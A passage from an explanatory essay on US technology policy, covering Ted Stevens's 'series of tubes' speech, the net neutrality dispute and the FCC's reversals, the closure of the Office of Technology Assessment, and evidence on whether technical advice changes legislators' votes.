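Giving some packets priority does not create capacity either. It shortens their wait by making other packets wait longer. In the example above, priority on a half-full link would save a packet 1.2 ms on average, which is too little to matter. On a link that is 99 percent full, it could save over a tenth of a second, which matters for a telephone call. ISPs therefore had a reasonable technical case for managing traffic on crowded links, but not for claiming that the internet needed it everywhere.

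The military did have separate networks, but congestion was probably not the main reason. Felten mentioned secrecy and the need for a backup if somebody attacked the public internet, and offered an informed guess that congestion ranked "pretty far down the list". He cited no document, but his explanation is the better one for a network that carries secrets.

### Two tiers

Two days after the speech, MediaCitizen's *Stevens Stammers While the Internet Burns* (2006), a post on a blog that campaigned for net neutrality, quoted another line from it. Stevens said he feared turning the internet into "a two-tiered system", which he said was "exactly what those who are pleading for Net Neutrality would do".

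Stevens had this backwards. Supporters wanted the amendment in order to prevent an internet with a fast tier for companies that pay extra and a slower one for everyone else. MediaCitizen joked that his aides must have shuffled his cards. Stevens may have meant that heavy commercial traffic would push ordinary users into a worse service, which would fit the rest of the speech. But he also suggested that big senders should pay for extra capacity, which is closer to two tiers than anything Snowe and Dorgan proposed.

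He also exaggerated what the amendment would do. InternetNews quotes him telling Snowe that under her approach nobody could charge anyone "for massively invading this world of the Internet". But Google and Yahoo already paid for their own connections. IT World Canada describes the amendment as aimed at extra charges based on the type of content, which is different from charging a company more for a bigger connection.

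These mistakes mattered more than calling an email "an internet" because they concerned the proposal the committee was about to vote on.

Finally, he argued that Congress should not act until somebody could show a real violation of net neutrality "that hits you and me". This is a policy judgment, so it can't be technically wrong, though it faces Collingridge's dilemma.

### How the clip spread

The speech became famous almost by accident. According to a timeline by Public Knowledge, a Washington group that supported net neutrality, an intern named Bill Herman had bought a digital recorder for his dissertation interviews and had been recording nearly everything since. He recorded the committee's webcast from a colleague's laptop so that another colleague, who was out of the office, could listen later.

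The group posted the clip at 5:59 p.m. and alerted its press list the next morning. The journalist Ryan Singel published excerpts on a Wired blog that afternoon, and many later accounts relied on his transcription. The speech reached the large link-sharing sites over the weekend. BoingBoing called it "hilariously awful", and the headline on Digg described Stevens as downloading the entire internet and complaining that it was slow. By 3 July there was a T-shirt, and by 8 July there were also a folk song and a techno remix. A podcaster cut the recording into a mock interview, which at least one commentator mistook for a real one.

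Jon Stewart played the remarks on *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme, on 12 July. He suggested that perhaps the email was late because Stevens didn't seem to know anything about computers or the internet, although "you're just the guy in charge of regulating it". A week later, according to MediaCitizen (2006), the programme returned to Stevens's comments to show what the internet might look like without net neutrality. By mid-July, a web search for his name and the phrase found about 200,000 links. In late August, Bohemian's *A Series of Tubes* (2006) still called him the laughing stock of the internet.

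The clip helped supporters of net neutrality by giving them a villain and a catchphrase. In May, McCain had said that ordinary Americans rarely used the term "net neutrality" just months before. Josh Silver, who ran the campaign group Free Press, told the Los Angeles Times that Stevens had shown how much "he and his colleagues don't understand the fundamental issues". MoveOn, a liberal campaign group, circulated the techno remix.

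Public Knowledge said it had not wanted to embarrass Stevens, only to give people "an inside view of what can go on at a markup". That may be sincere, though its original post told listeners that the whole ten minutes were worth hearing.

Some people objected to the mockery early. On 6 July a technology policy blog asked for "More Educating; Less Snickering". In *Tangled Up Tubes*, a column for the broadcasting trade, Eggerton thought the jokes entertained people without advancing the debate, and made MoveOn look less serious. He noted with some pleasure that demand for the remix was so high that the original download would take fifty minutes, which he called the sort of clogging Stevens had warned about. The congestion was around one popular file, and Eggerton got past it by linking to a copy elsewhere.

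### His defenders

Stevens had used computers long before the speech. In January 1987 a trade paper for government computing interviewed him as one of the few senior officials and congressional leaders who regularly used a personal computer. Route Fifty's *Ted Stevens, IT Visionary* (2007) says he sounded like an avid early adopter. By 2006 he was also a keen user of the BlackBerry, an early smartphone for email. He told reporters that "a big scientist" had written to him to say "tubes" was absolutely right.

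Communications lobbyists defended him too, including some who disagreed with him about net neutrality. Truthdig's *Defenders of Ted 'Series of Tubes' Stevens* quotes a Mercury News report in which a defender named Sutherland said Stevens had chaired 26 hearings on communications and sat through half a dozen listening sessions, some lasting all day. Sutherland, who claimed to talk to him about these subjects almost daily, said Stevens understood the technical, legal and economic sides of new technologies.

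This is weak evidence of what Stevens understood. Lobbyists had reason to flatter the chairman of the committee that handled their business, and a person can use email for twenty years without learning why a message arrives late. But it does rule out the possibility that nobody had ever told him about the subject. After 26 hearings he still believed that film traffic had delayed his email, so either no witness had explained what delays email or he had not taken it in.

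We also can't tell much from a single recording about how Stevens compared with his colleagues, because few people listened as closely to recordings of them. InternetNews reports that Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat in the House who supported net neutrality, had asked, "Who the hell knows what network neutrality really means?"

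## Did misunderstanding decide the fight over net neutrality?

On the day of the "tubes" speech, the Senate Commerce Committee rejected Olympia Snowe and Byron Dorgan's net neutrality amendment on an 11–11 tie, which counts as a defeat. All ten Democrats voted for it, and Snowe was the only Republican to join them. The amendment would have passed if Ted Stevens had switched sides, but that doesn't show that his confusion about why his email was late decided the matter for the whole country.

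Senator Ted Stevens would probably have voted the same way even if he had understood network engineering. Senators who understood the issue much better than he did voted with him. The FCC, which had far more expertise than any senator, later reversed itself three times, each time after the White House had changed hands.

The amendment would have made it illegal for ISPs to treat traffic differently because of its "source, destination or ownership", according to *Senate Panel Kills Net Neutrality*, a trade-press report of the vote. Stevens's bill referred the question to the FCC instead. It also contained a "Consumer Internet Bill of Rights", which would have required ISPs to let customers run any legal application or service. Under that wording, an ISP could not have blocked a rival's film service but could have delivered its own films faster.

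### The case for a rule

Google, Microsoft and eBay wanted a strong rule. Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols and by then worked for Google, made their case to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2006. He said the core of the network was deliberately "stupid" and just passed packets along "like little electronic postcards", while the computers at the edges did the complex work. Tim Berners-Lee could therefore launch the World Wide Web without asking any ISP for permission, and the founders of Yahoo, Amazon and Google could start their companies the same way. If ISPs began to charge for good delivery, the next inventor might need a deal with each of them first.

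Cerf said he would not have been worried if customers could easily switch ISPs. But in 2004, according to FCC figures, only 53 percent of Americans could choose between cable and telephone broadband. Another 28 percent could get only one of the two, and 19 percent could get neither. All other kinds of broadband together had 1.3 percent of the market, down from 2.9 percent five years earlier.

Dorgan had read that a Verizon executive wanted to end Google's "free lunch". He objected that customers already paid a monthly fee to reach whatever sites they wanted.

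### The case against one

The telephone and cable companies said they needed new sources of income to pay for faster networks. John Ensign, a Nevada Republican, gave the example of a telephone company that builds a fibre line carrying 30 megabits per second and expects to recover the cost by selling television over it. If the law made the company guarantee Google or Yahoo the same access for their video, he said, those services might use up the line's capacity. Lenders would then expect a lower return and might refuse to finance the line. Ensign noted that the United States had already slipped from 11th to 16th in the world in broadband deployment.

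Cerf replied that people in Japan and South Korea could get up to 100 megabits per second for $50 a month, with no restrictions on how they used it. That shows a neutral network can be fast, but those countries are much more densely populated and so cheaper to wire. Ensign expected that technology would eventually provide all the bandwidth anyone needed. His argument therefore supported a temporary exemption for new networks better than it supported no rule at all.

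John Sununu, a New Hampshire Republican with two engineering degrees from MIT, had a different objection. At the May hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 2686, the Communications, Consumer's Choice, and Broadband Deployment Act of 2006* (2011), he said that the proposed rule depended on guesses about what ISPs might do and how the market would respond. He argued that Congress could regulate later if the market failed.

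This is a reasonable argument for waiting, though Sununu was too confident that Congress would be able to act later. He was also wrong to claim that the internet had succeeded "effectively with no rules whatsoever". In the 1990s most people reached the internet by telephone, and federal rules required telephone companies to let them dial any ISP they chose and to sell lines to ISPs on equal terms. Cerf had explained this to the committee in February. Snowe and Dorgan were trying to restore part of those rules in a new setting, and the rules had not stopped the internet from growing.

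Both sides had a lot of money at stake. Stevens said that supporters of net neutrality "want to use the Internet for their own end profit". He was right about Google, but the same was true of AT&T.

### Would a better-informed chairman have voted differently?

Stevens opened the February hearing with a clear and fair summary of the dispute. He said the committee's decision would affect whether ISPs could earn enough to justify investing billions, and whether the internet would remain a marketplace of ideas "with no gatekeeper". His staff presumably wrote this, but it shows that somebody in his office understood the question months before June.

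The other votes are better evidence. All but one of the committee's 22 members voted with their party, and how much they knew predicts very little about how they voted. At a hearing in May, John McCain praised the "dumb pipe" for producing an abundance of innovation and warned that ISPs with little competition might be tempted to harm their customers, but he later voted against the amendment. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, said at the same hearing, "I don't know yet how to solve this net neutrality issue", and he voted for the amendment. Sununu, who probably knew more engineering than anyone else on the committee, voted with Stevens.

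Better information might have answered one of Stevens's complaints about net neutrality. He told eWEEK six days before the vote that "nobody knows what it means", and Anna Eshoo, who supported net neutrality, had said much the same. But the amendment contained a definition. Snowe and Dorgan had also considered hard cases, such as McCain's example of an emergency call that has to get through. The bill they introduced in May would have let ISPs prioritize a whole type of traffic, provided they did not charge for it.

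The telephone companies understood the term well enough. In December 2006 AT&T needed the FCC's approval to buy BellSouth, another telephone company. To get it, AT&T promised that for two years it would not sell any service that favoured or slowed packets on its wired broadband network because of their "source, ownership or destination". Those are the three grounds in the amendment the committee had rejected six months earlier.

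Stevens also wanted to see a real violation before Congress acted. One had occurred in 2005, when a small telephone company called Madison River blocked its customers from making calls over the internet with Vonage, and the FCC made it stop. Cerf cited the case in his written testimony in February. Stevens could still have said that one small company did not justify a new law, especially since the FCC had dealt with it quickly.

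But the FCC had acted under its powers over telephone companies, and a few months later it freed their broadband services from those rules. This undermined Stevens's plan to use the commission "as an arbiter", because courts later held that it lacked the power to act as one. Few people were sure of that in 2006, and the FCC itself believed it had the power. Knowing otherwise probably would not have changed Stevens's mind. He had told the February hearing that Kevin Martin, the FCC's Republican chairman, thought regulation unnecessary, so he knew roughly what the commission would decide.

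Even a different vote in committee would probably not have produced a law. Earlier that month the House had rejected a similar amendment by 269 votes to 152. Opponents in the Senate could also stop the bill unless it had 60 votes, and Ron Wyden, by then a senator, announced that he would try to stop it because it did not protect net neutrality. InternetNews wrote in July that Stevens "has the votes", but he never found 60. The bill died at the end of the year. In helping to defeat it, supporters of net neutrality also helped to defeat its consumer bill of rights, which would have written a rule against blocking into law.

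Democrats controlled both chambers from January 2007. Snowe and Dorgan reintroduced their bill that month, and it never got out of committee.

### Two categories from 1996

Dorgan told the February hearing that "we wouldn't be needing this hearing" if the FCC had not classified broadband as an "information service". The term comes from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the same huge statute that contained Exon's indecency ban and Section 230. The Sixth Circuit's *In re* (2025), the appeals court ruling that eventually decided the question, sets out the act's two definitions:

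- A *telecommunications service* sells the public the transmission of information that users choose, between points that users choose, "without change in the form or content". The law treats its provider as a common carrier, like a railway, which must charge reasonable rates and may not discriminate unfairly among customers.
- An *information service* uses telecommunications to let customers do things with information, such as create, store, change or retrieve it. Its provider is not a common carrier, and the FCC has little power over it.

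These categories suited the dial-up internet, where each applied to a different company. A customer of America Online used the telephone company's line, a telecommunications service, to reach America Online's computers, an information service.

A broadband company sells the line and the internet access as one product. It delivers packets unchanged, much as a telephone line carries speech. But it also translates website names into numerical addresses and has often supplied an email account, and its customers buy the connection to retrieve information. In 2005 the Supreme Court had to decide whether cable companies were "offering" transmission or using it only to provide something else. Six justices found the word ambiguous. Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that brings pizzas to customers' houses but denies that it offers delivery.

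Bennett Moses describes this kind of misfit, in which a new technology leaves lawyers unable to tell how an existing rule applies. Congress had its facts right in 1996, but it wrote categories for an arrangement that was about to disappear and has never replaced them.

### The FCC changes its mind

The commission had to decide which category to use, and the choice largely determined whether it could require net neutrality.

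| FCC decision | What the FCC did | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2007 | Classified cable, telephone and mobile broadband, in turn, as information services | Upheld the cable decision in 2005 |
| 2008 | Ordered Comcast to stop secretly slowing file-sharing traffic | Overturned the order in 2010 for lack of authority |
| 2010 | Adopted net neutrality rules but kept the classification | Struck down the main rules in 2014 |
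| 2015 | Reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted new rules | Upheld the order in 2016 |
| 2017 | Returned to "information service" and dropped the rules | Upheld most of the order in 2019 |
| 2024 | Returned to "telecommunications service" and restored the rules | Struck down the order in January 2025 |

The 2014 ruling allowed the FCC to impose rules of this kind only on common carriers, and the FCC had itself declared that ISPs were not common carriers. To stop an ISP from slowing Netflix, the FCC now had to apply law designed for telephone monopolies and then waive most of it. The government itself said the 2024 order waived "the bulk" of those requirements, including price regulation.

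The Comcast case is the one clear example of someone crossing party lines because of new facts. After tests in 2007 showed that the company was interfering with file-sharing, Martin joined the commission's two Democrats and voted to make it stop. Stevens and Sununu had asked to see a real problem before anyone regulated, and this was one, but it did not persuade Congress.

From 2010 on, each of these votes was three to two, with Democrats for net neutrality rules and Republicans against. The same engineers, economists and lawyers advised all the commissioners. If misunderstanding had been the main obstacle, an agency with that much expertise should eventually have settled on an answer.

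### The end of deference

The FCC could reverse itself so often because a 1984 Supreme Court case, *Chevron*, required courts to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge, even if the judges would have read it differently. In its 2005 cable decision, the Supreme Court added that the FCC could change its interpretation if it gave good reasons. The appeals court in Washington therefore upheld the 2015 order and later most of the order reversing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains.

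In June 2024, two months after the FCC restored its rules, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the decision, used net neutrality as an example of agencies switching positions back and forth, according to Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, Applying Loper Bright, Rejects FCC's Net Neutrality Regulations* (2025).

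The Sixth Circuit, which sits in Cincinnati, then heard the ISPs' challenge to the 2024 order. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. An information service is "the offering of a capability" to do things such as retrieve information.
2. ISPs connect customers to websites, and so offer them the capability to retrieve and use what is there.
3. ISPs therefore provide an information service, and the law forbids the FCC to treat them as common carriers.
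4. The FCC has no other power that would support the rules, so the rules fall.

This reading is defensible, but it isn't the only one. A telephone also lets callers retrieve information from whoever answers, yet telephone companies are the standard example of common carriers. The judges also wrote that the FCC had held one position for almost twenty years before 2015, which oversimplifies the history. Until 2005, telephone companies had to sell the transmission part of their broadband service as common carriers.

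Free Press and other supporters of the rules asked the full court to rehear the case. The court refused, and in August 2025 they decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, which they did not trust to rule in their favour (Free Press, 2025).

The judges said they could now "end the FCC's vacillations", and they probably have. ISPs and their customers gain from rules that stay the same from one election to the next. But the ruling means the FCC cannot change the classification if the technology or the market changes. As with the Delaney Clause, only Congress can now update the statute. Members have introduced many bills, some with basic net neutrality rules and others that would reclassify broadband, but none has become law. The Congressional Research Service expects similar trouble for other agencies. Their old orders are fairly safe, but a new order may fail even if it uses a legal theory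 that courts accepted before.

### What remains in the states

The ISPs' victory over the FCC also weakened their defence against state laws. Federal appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot override state rules in a field it has no authority to regulate. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, after the federal repeal, and Washington state has one too. The law firm Perkins Coie notes in *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025) that such laws influence what ISPs do nationwide.

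The Trump administration has since tried another way to limit state net neutrality rules, by attaching conditions to broadband grants. In 2021 Congress created a programme of about $42 billion to bring broadband to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which distributes the money, updated the grant terms in November 2025. Under these terms, a state that accepts a grant must agree not to enforce net neutrality or price rules against any ISP that receives part of the money.

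Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who campaigns for net neutrality, describes what this would mean for her state in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026). About 69 percent of California's $1.42 billion grant would go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX. The condition would last fourteen years and cover everything those companies sell in California, including mobile service, not just the connections the grant pays for.

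California accepted the money in early November 2026 but disputed the condition. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it was the last state to accept. The state's utilities commission said in a letter that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The federal government gave the letter little weight, as reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). The NTIA replied that the award's terms are "the entire agreement", as quoted in *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (The Dispute Index, 2026). If that is right, the administration will have used a contract to get what the FCC could not get through preemption. There is no federal net neutrality rule, and the strongest state law may soon be unenforceable against most of the big ISPs in the state.

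### What happened to traffic and investment

Twenty years of changing rules have produced a little evidence about which side was right on discrimination and almost none about which was right on investment.

ISPs did discriminate when they had a reason to and no clear rule stopped them. Madison River blocked a competitor to its telephone business. Comcast slowed file-sharing and said it was managing congestion, but it had not told its customers. Later AT&T and Verizon exempted their own video apps from customers' data limits, which made rival apps more expensive to use. Van Schewick points out that they stopped soon after California could enforce its law, in 2021. AT&T ended the practice in other states as well, because, it said, the internet does not recognise state borders. (Some customers lost free video as a result, so not everybody was better off.)

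Another of her examples is weaker. In 2018, during what was then California's largest recorded wildfire, Verizon slowed a fire department's mobile connection until it was almost unusable, and told the firefighters to buy a more expensive plan. Verizon was applying a data limit to all the department's traffic, so a rule against treating traffic differently because of its source would probably not have prevented the slowdown. California passed a separate law for emergency services the following year.

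Federal rules did not stop every form of discrimination either. In late 2015, while the FCC's strictest rules were in force, T-Mobile began reducing the quality of most video unless customers opted out. Researchers at Northeastern University measured mobile networks in 2018 and early 2019 and found that American carriers commonly slowed video at all hours, even when the network was unlikely to be busy. But the separate fast lanes that campaigners had feared did not become common after the federal repeal. Nobody can say how much of this was due to California's law, fear of new federal rules, or a lack of demand.

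The investment figures are even harder to interpret. By the telephone industry's own count, American broadband companies' capital spending fell by a few percent between 2014 and 2016, rose in 2018 after the repeal, and fell back in 2019. Changes that small could easily come from the timing of a few large upgrades. Some economists who have tried to isolate the effect of the rules find that the rules reduced spending on fibre, while others find no effect.

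A company that lays fibre expects to use it for decades, but no federal net neutrality regime after 2010 lasted seven years. An ISP that expected the next president to reverse the rules had little reason to change its plans because of them, so the reversals made it hard to tell how the rules affected investment. In 2017 the FCC concluded that its 2015 rules had discouraged investment. In 2024 it concluded that the evidence did not show this, although much of the argument was still about the same few years of spending.

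## Why do legislators lack technical advice, and does having it help?

Congress still had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), when the Senate voted for James Exon's indecency ban in June 1995. The OTA had up to 143 employees, plus contractors, and a budget of $21.3 million. It closed on 29 September, according to its own *The OTA Legacy*. About ten weeks later, House and Senate negotiators restored the indecency standard by one vote.

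Five members of the House introduced a bill in October 2026 to bring the office back. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) blames the closure for depriving Congress of unbiased expertise "as we entered the digital age". The dates support this explanation only loosely, since the Senate's debate on the ban went badly while the office was still open. The encryption dispute had also shown that experts can make poor policy. But Congress lost a lot of expertise in 1995 and has replaced only part of it.

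### How a question became a report

Congress created the office in 1972 because most of its technical advice came from the executive branch. The people who testified in favour of a programme were often the ones who would spend the money. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* recounts. A study usually went like this:

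1. The chair of a committee asked for it, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The office's director or board could also start a study, but an ordinary member of Congress could not.
2. The board decided whether to go ahead. It had six senators and six representatives, half from each party.
3. The staff hired contractors and assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, including people who disagreed with each other.
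4. Outside reviewers criticised the draft.
5. The office published a report that set out Congress's options and their likely effects, but did not recommend one.

It produced about 750 documents this way, from full assessments to short background papers.

One of the Office of Technology Assessment's best-known studies was about lie detectors. In 1983, while the Reagan administration was planning to test many more government employees, a House committee asked whether the machines worked. The office reviewed the existing research and found some evidence that they could help investigate a specific crime, but very little that they could screen staff for honesty. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them to screen job applicants.

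The study gave supporters of the ban a respected summary of the science, but unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for it. Congress exempted government employers from the ban, although the plan to test government employees had prompted the study. The advice seems to have had the most effect where members already had political reasons to follow it.

Ted Stevens, the senator who gave the "tubes" speech, sat on the office's board for years and chaired it for part of the 1980s. He therefore once had unusually good access to technical advice, though mostly before the public used the internet.

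### The case for closing it

The office took years to earn the trust of both parties. *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper that supports reviving the office, reports that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Some board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board later stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and a new director deliberately stayed out of party fights.

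In 1983, President Reagan proposed building a shield against nuclear missiles. The next year, the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The director sent it to three reviewers, who praised it, and he refused to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the reviewers were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence. It accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit Reagan's plan, though the same Heritage paper praised the office's quality control in general.

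Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and wanted to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. They made several arguments for closing the office:

- It was slow. Full studies could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said later that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided.
- Others could do the work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written before the closure, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could "probably" pick up many of its duties.
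- Few members used it. Because requests came through committee chairs, most of Congress had little reason to defend it.

Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, admitted that the office had done "a good job". Some members of his party wanted to keep part of it. Henry Hyde of Illinois argued that a source of objective advice could save far more than it cost, and the House adopted an amendment to move the office's work to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the move would damage the research service. Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, said that the other agencies were busy with different jobs and that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, employed accountants rather than scientists. In the end, Congress closed the office without transferring its work.

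The complaint about speed was fair. The Senate voted on Exon's ban four and a half months after he introduced it, so a full assessment would have come too late. The argument about duplication looks weaker, because Congress began paying GAO for technology assessments seven years later and has been building up its capacity since.

Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, blames House Speaker Newt Gingrich for the office's closure and describes it as an act in support of ignorance and deference to industry. But Gingrich was one of the few congressional leaders who publicly opposed Exon's ban, so hostility to technical knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. The Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of demand, which fits better with how few members fought for the office.

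### What remained

Congress also cut its committee staff in 1995. These are the people who draft bills, organise hearings and are supposed to know a subject well. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, and Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, tracked the numbers using the telephone directories of the two chambers:

| Staff | 1994 | 1995 | Newest count |
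|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,947 | 1,258 | 1,170 (2023) |
| Senate committees | 1,094 | 915 | 1,194 (2022) |
| House leaders' offices | 112 | 125 | 188 (2023) |
| House members' own offices | 7,284 | 6,502 | 6,680 (2023) |

House committees lost more than a third of their staff in one year and have never recovered, whereas Senate committees now have more staff than before the cut. The claim that Congress gutted its expertise therefore fits the House much better than the Senate. These staff counts, taken from telephone directories, also don't measure expertise, since a committee could replace a lawyer with an engineer and the total would stay the same.

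A House member has about 15 staff, only eight or so of them in Washington, and they cover every subject from farming to Ukraine. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, which gave Congress more reason to write precise statutes. At a House hearing after the ruling, conservative and liberal experts all recommended hiring more people, Saksa reported in Roll Call.

One of Congress's three main substitutes for the old office is the Congressional Research Service, which has around 600 employees to cover all subjects. It answers members' questions and writes briefings, often quickly.

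GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 with 49 analysts. The team has since grown to more than 100 people, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and gave over 90 technical consultations in 2024. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments, including unfinished ones, and eight of the 44 have AI in the title.

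That growth may not last. GAO as a whole had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in 2025 but has requested funding for only 3,210 in 2027, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* limits most hiring to essential posts. Meanwhile, demand for its scientific work has been growing, as Dodaro (2025), then head of the agency, told the Senate.

The third substitute is borrowed staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress, which started in 2016, had placed more than a hundred technologists there by the mid-2020s. Fellows help offices that could not otherwise afford an engineer, but most stay only about a year, and someone other than Congress pays them. In 2023 Politico reported that a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress, and critics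 questioned whether such advice was neutral.

### Two hearings that people remember

In 2011 the House Judiciary Committee considered the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have let the government get court orders against foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. ISPs would then have had to stop translating those sites' names into numerical addresses. Network engineers objected that users could bypass the block by getting the address from a foreign computer. Their second objection was that they were introducing digital signatures so that computers could detect forged addresses, and an ISP that redirected its customers would look much like a forger.

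None of the six witnesses the committee heard in November was a network engineer, and only Google's representative firmly opposed the bill. At the December markup, members joked about not being nerds. Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican who opposed the bill, told his colleagues to bring in some nerds before they performed surgery on the internet.

The committee did have access to technical advice. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, had warned committee member Zoe Lofgren in writing that the blocking was unlikely to work. The committee still voted down most of the amendments that she and other critics proposed. In January 2012 the bill's sponsors retreated on address-blocking, so the engineers had some influence. But a protest a few days later stopped the bill. Wikipedia and thousands of other sites blacked out their pages, angry voters contacted Congress, and within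 a day or two dozens of members had come out against it.

Patrick Leahy sponsored the Senate's version. He had understood the internet better than most senators in 1995 and had opposed Exon's ban, but on copyright he sided with the film and music industries.

In April 2018, 44 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, for about five hours. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of the company's users without their consent. Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Republican from Utah, asked how Facebook could sustain a business whose users didn't pay. "Senator, we run ads," Zuckerberg replied. It became the hearing's most famous exchange.

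Hatch may have known the answer. He had led the Senate Republicans' technology task force, and he then argued that free services involve a trade-off that companies should be open about. Other senators asked good questions. Richard Blumenthal displayed the terms of service that the developer of the app behind the leak had given Facebook, which allowed the developer to sell users' data. Kamala Harris pressed Zuckerberg on whether Facebook had decided not to tell users about the leak. The next day, Ben Ray Luján, a House member from New Mexico, got Zuckerberg to confirm that Facebook collected data on people who had never signed up.

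Broadcasters and social media users picked out the silliest questions because those were funny, as they had with Stevens's speech. Such clips show almost nothing about how much the average senator knows. Measuring that would require grading every question in a sample of hearings. The clips do show that some members arrived badly prepared. Each member had only five minutes, so even the well-prepared ones had little time to follow up on an evasive answer.

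Better questions from legislators would probably not have produced a privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, so the committee's members had largely agreed on what to do. The bill never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger law.

### Does advice change votes?

Researchers have tested parts of this question, though none of the studies below followed a technology bill through Congress.

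The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments that Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In one experiment, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to start sending such letters. But the letters are cheap, bring in money and have no organised opponents, so this was a very easy test of whether research changes policy.

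In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) arranged for staff in an American state legislature to brief randomly selected members on particular bills. Briefed members were more likely to cosponsor those bills. The experiment is closer to what Congress does, although cosponsoring a bill is a smaller step than voting against one's party.

Information helps much less when people have already made up their minds. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures to interpret, such as how satisfied parents were with two schools. When the figures compared public with private providers, politicians often misread them to fit their existing views. Giving them more evidence made the bias worse. This was a survey, so wrong answers had no consequences, and politicians might read a briefing more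 carefully before a real decision.

Politicians do pay attention to what voters want. Before a 2008 vote on tax rebates in New Mexico, Butler and Nickerson (2011) polled the public and gave half of the state's 70 representatives the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* reports that these members were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. The study covered one vote in a small legislature, but the piracy bill followed the same pattern. The engineers' letters persuaded few members of Congress, but many changed their position in response to the protest.

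Together these studies suggest that technical advice helps most when members have no firm position and no powerful group has taken up the issue. Libel on message boards roughly met both conditions in 1995, while net neutrality met neither in 2006.

Studies of staff point the same way but are harder to interpret. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, compared House members over about two decades and found that those with more experienced legislative staff tended to get their bills further. Ambitious members may simply hire better people, however, and a bill can go far without being any good. (The indecency ban went all the way.)

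### Who fills the gap

Legislators without staff may turn to outside groups for bill text. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied bills drafted by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings together conservative state legislators and companies. Legislators were more likely to use its texts if they had little time and few resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. Lack of resources is a plausible explanation for the copying, but states with small legislatures differ from others in many ways, so the study doesn't prove that hiring more staff would reduce it.

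Staff can also give legislators a distorted picture of public opinion. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) surveyed 101 senior congressional staff and compared their guesses about opinion in their districts with polling. Many guesses were badly wrong, and staff who relied more on business and conservative groups were further off. Fewer than one in ten of the staff contacted replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

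Six of the largest technology companies together employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Moran. Lobbyists often know their subject very well, so committees have good reason to listen to them, but someone in the room has to be able to tell which parts of their advice are true and which merely suit the client. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) makes this argument about AI companies, whose lobbyists have been offering draft bills to congressional offices. This is probably the best case for in-house expertise, and it holds even if advice changes few floor votes, because most of a bill's wording is settled before then.

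### How Congress has informed itself about AI

Congress has put far more effort into learning about AI than it put into learning about the internet in 1995. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine "insight forums" with more than 150 experts, executives and campaigners. Musk, Zuckerberg and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, came to the first one, along with union and civil rights leaders.

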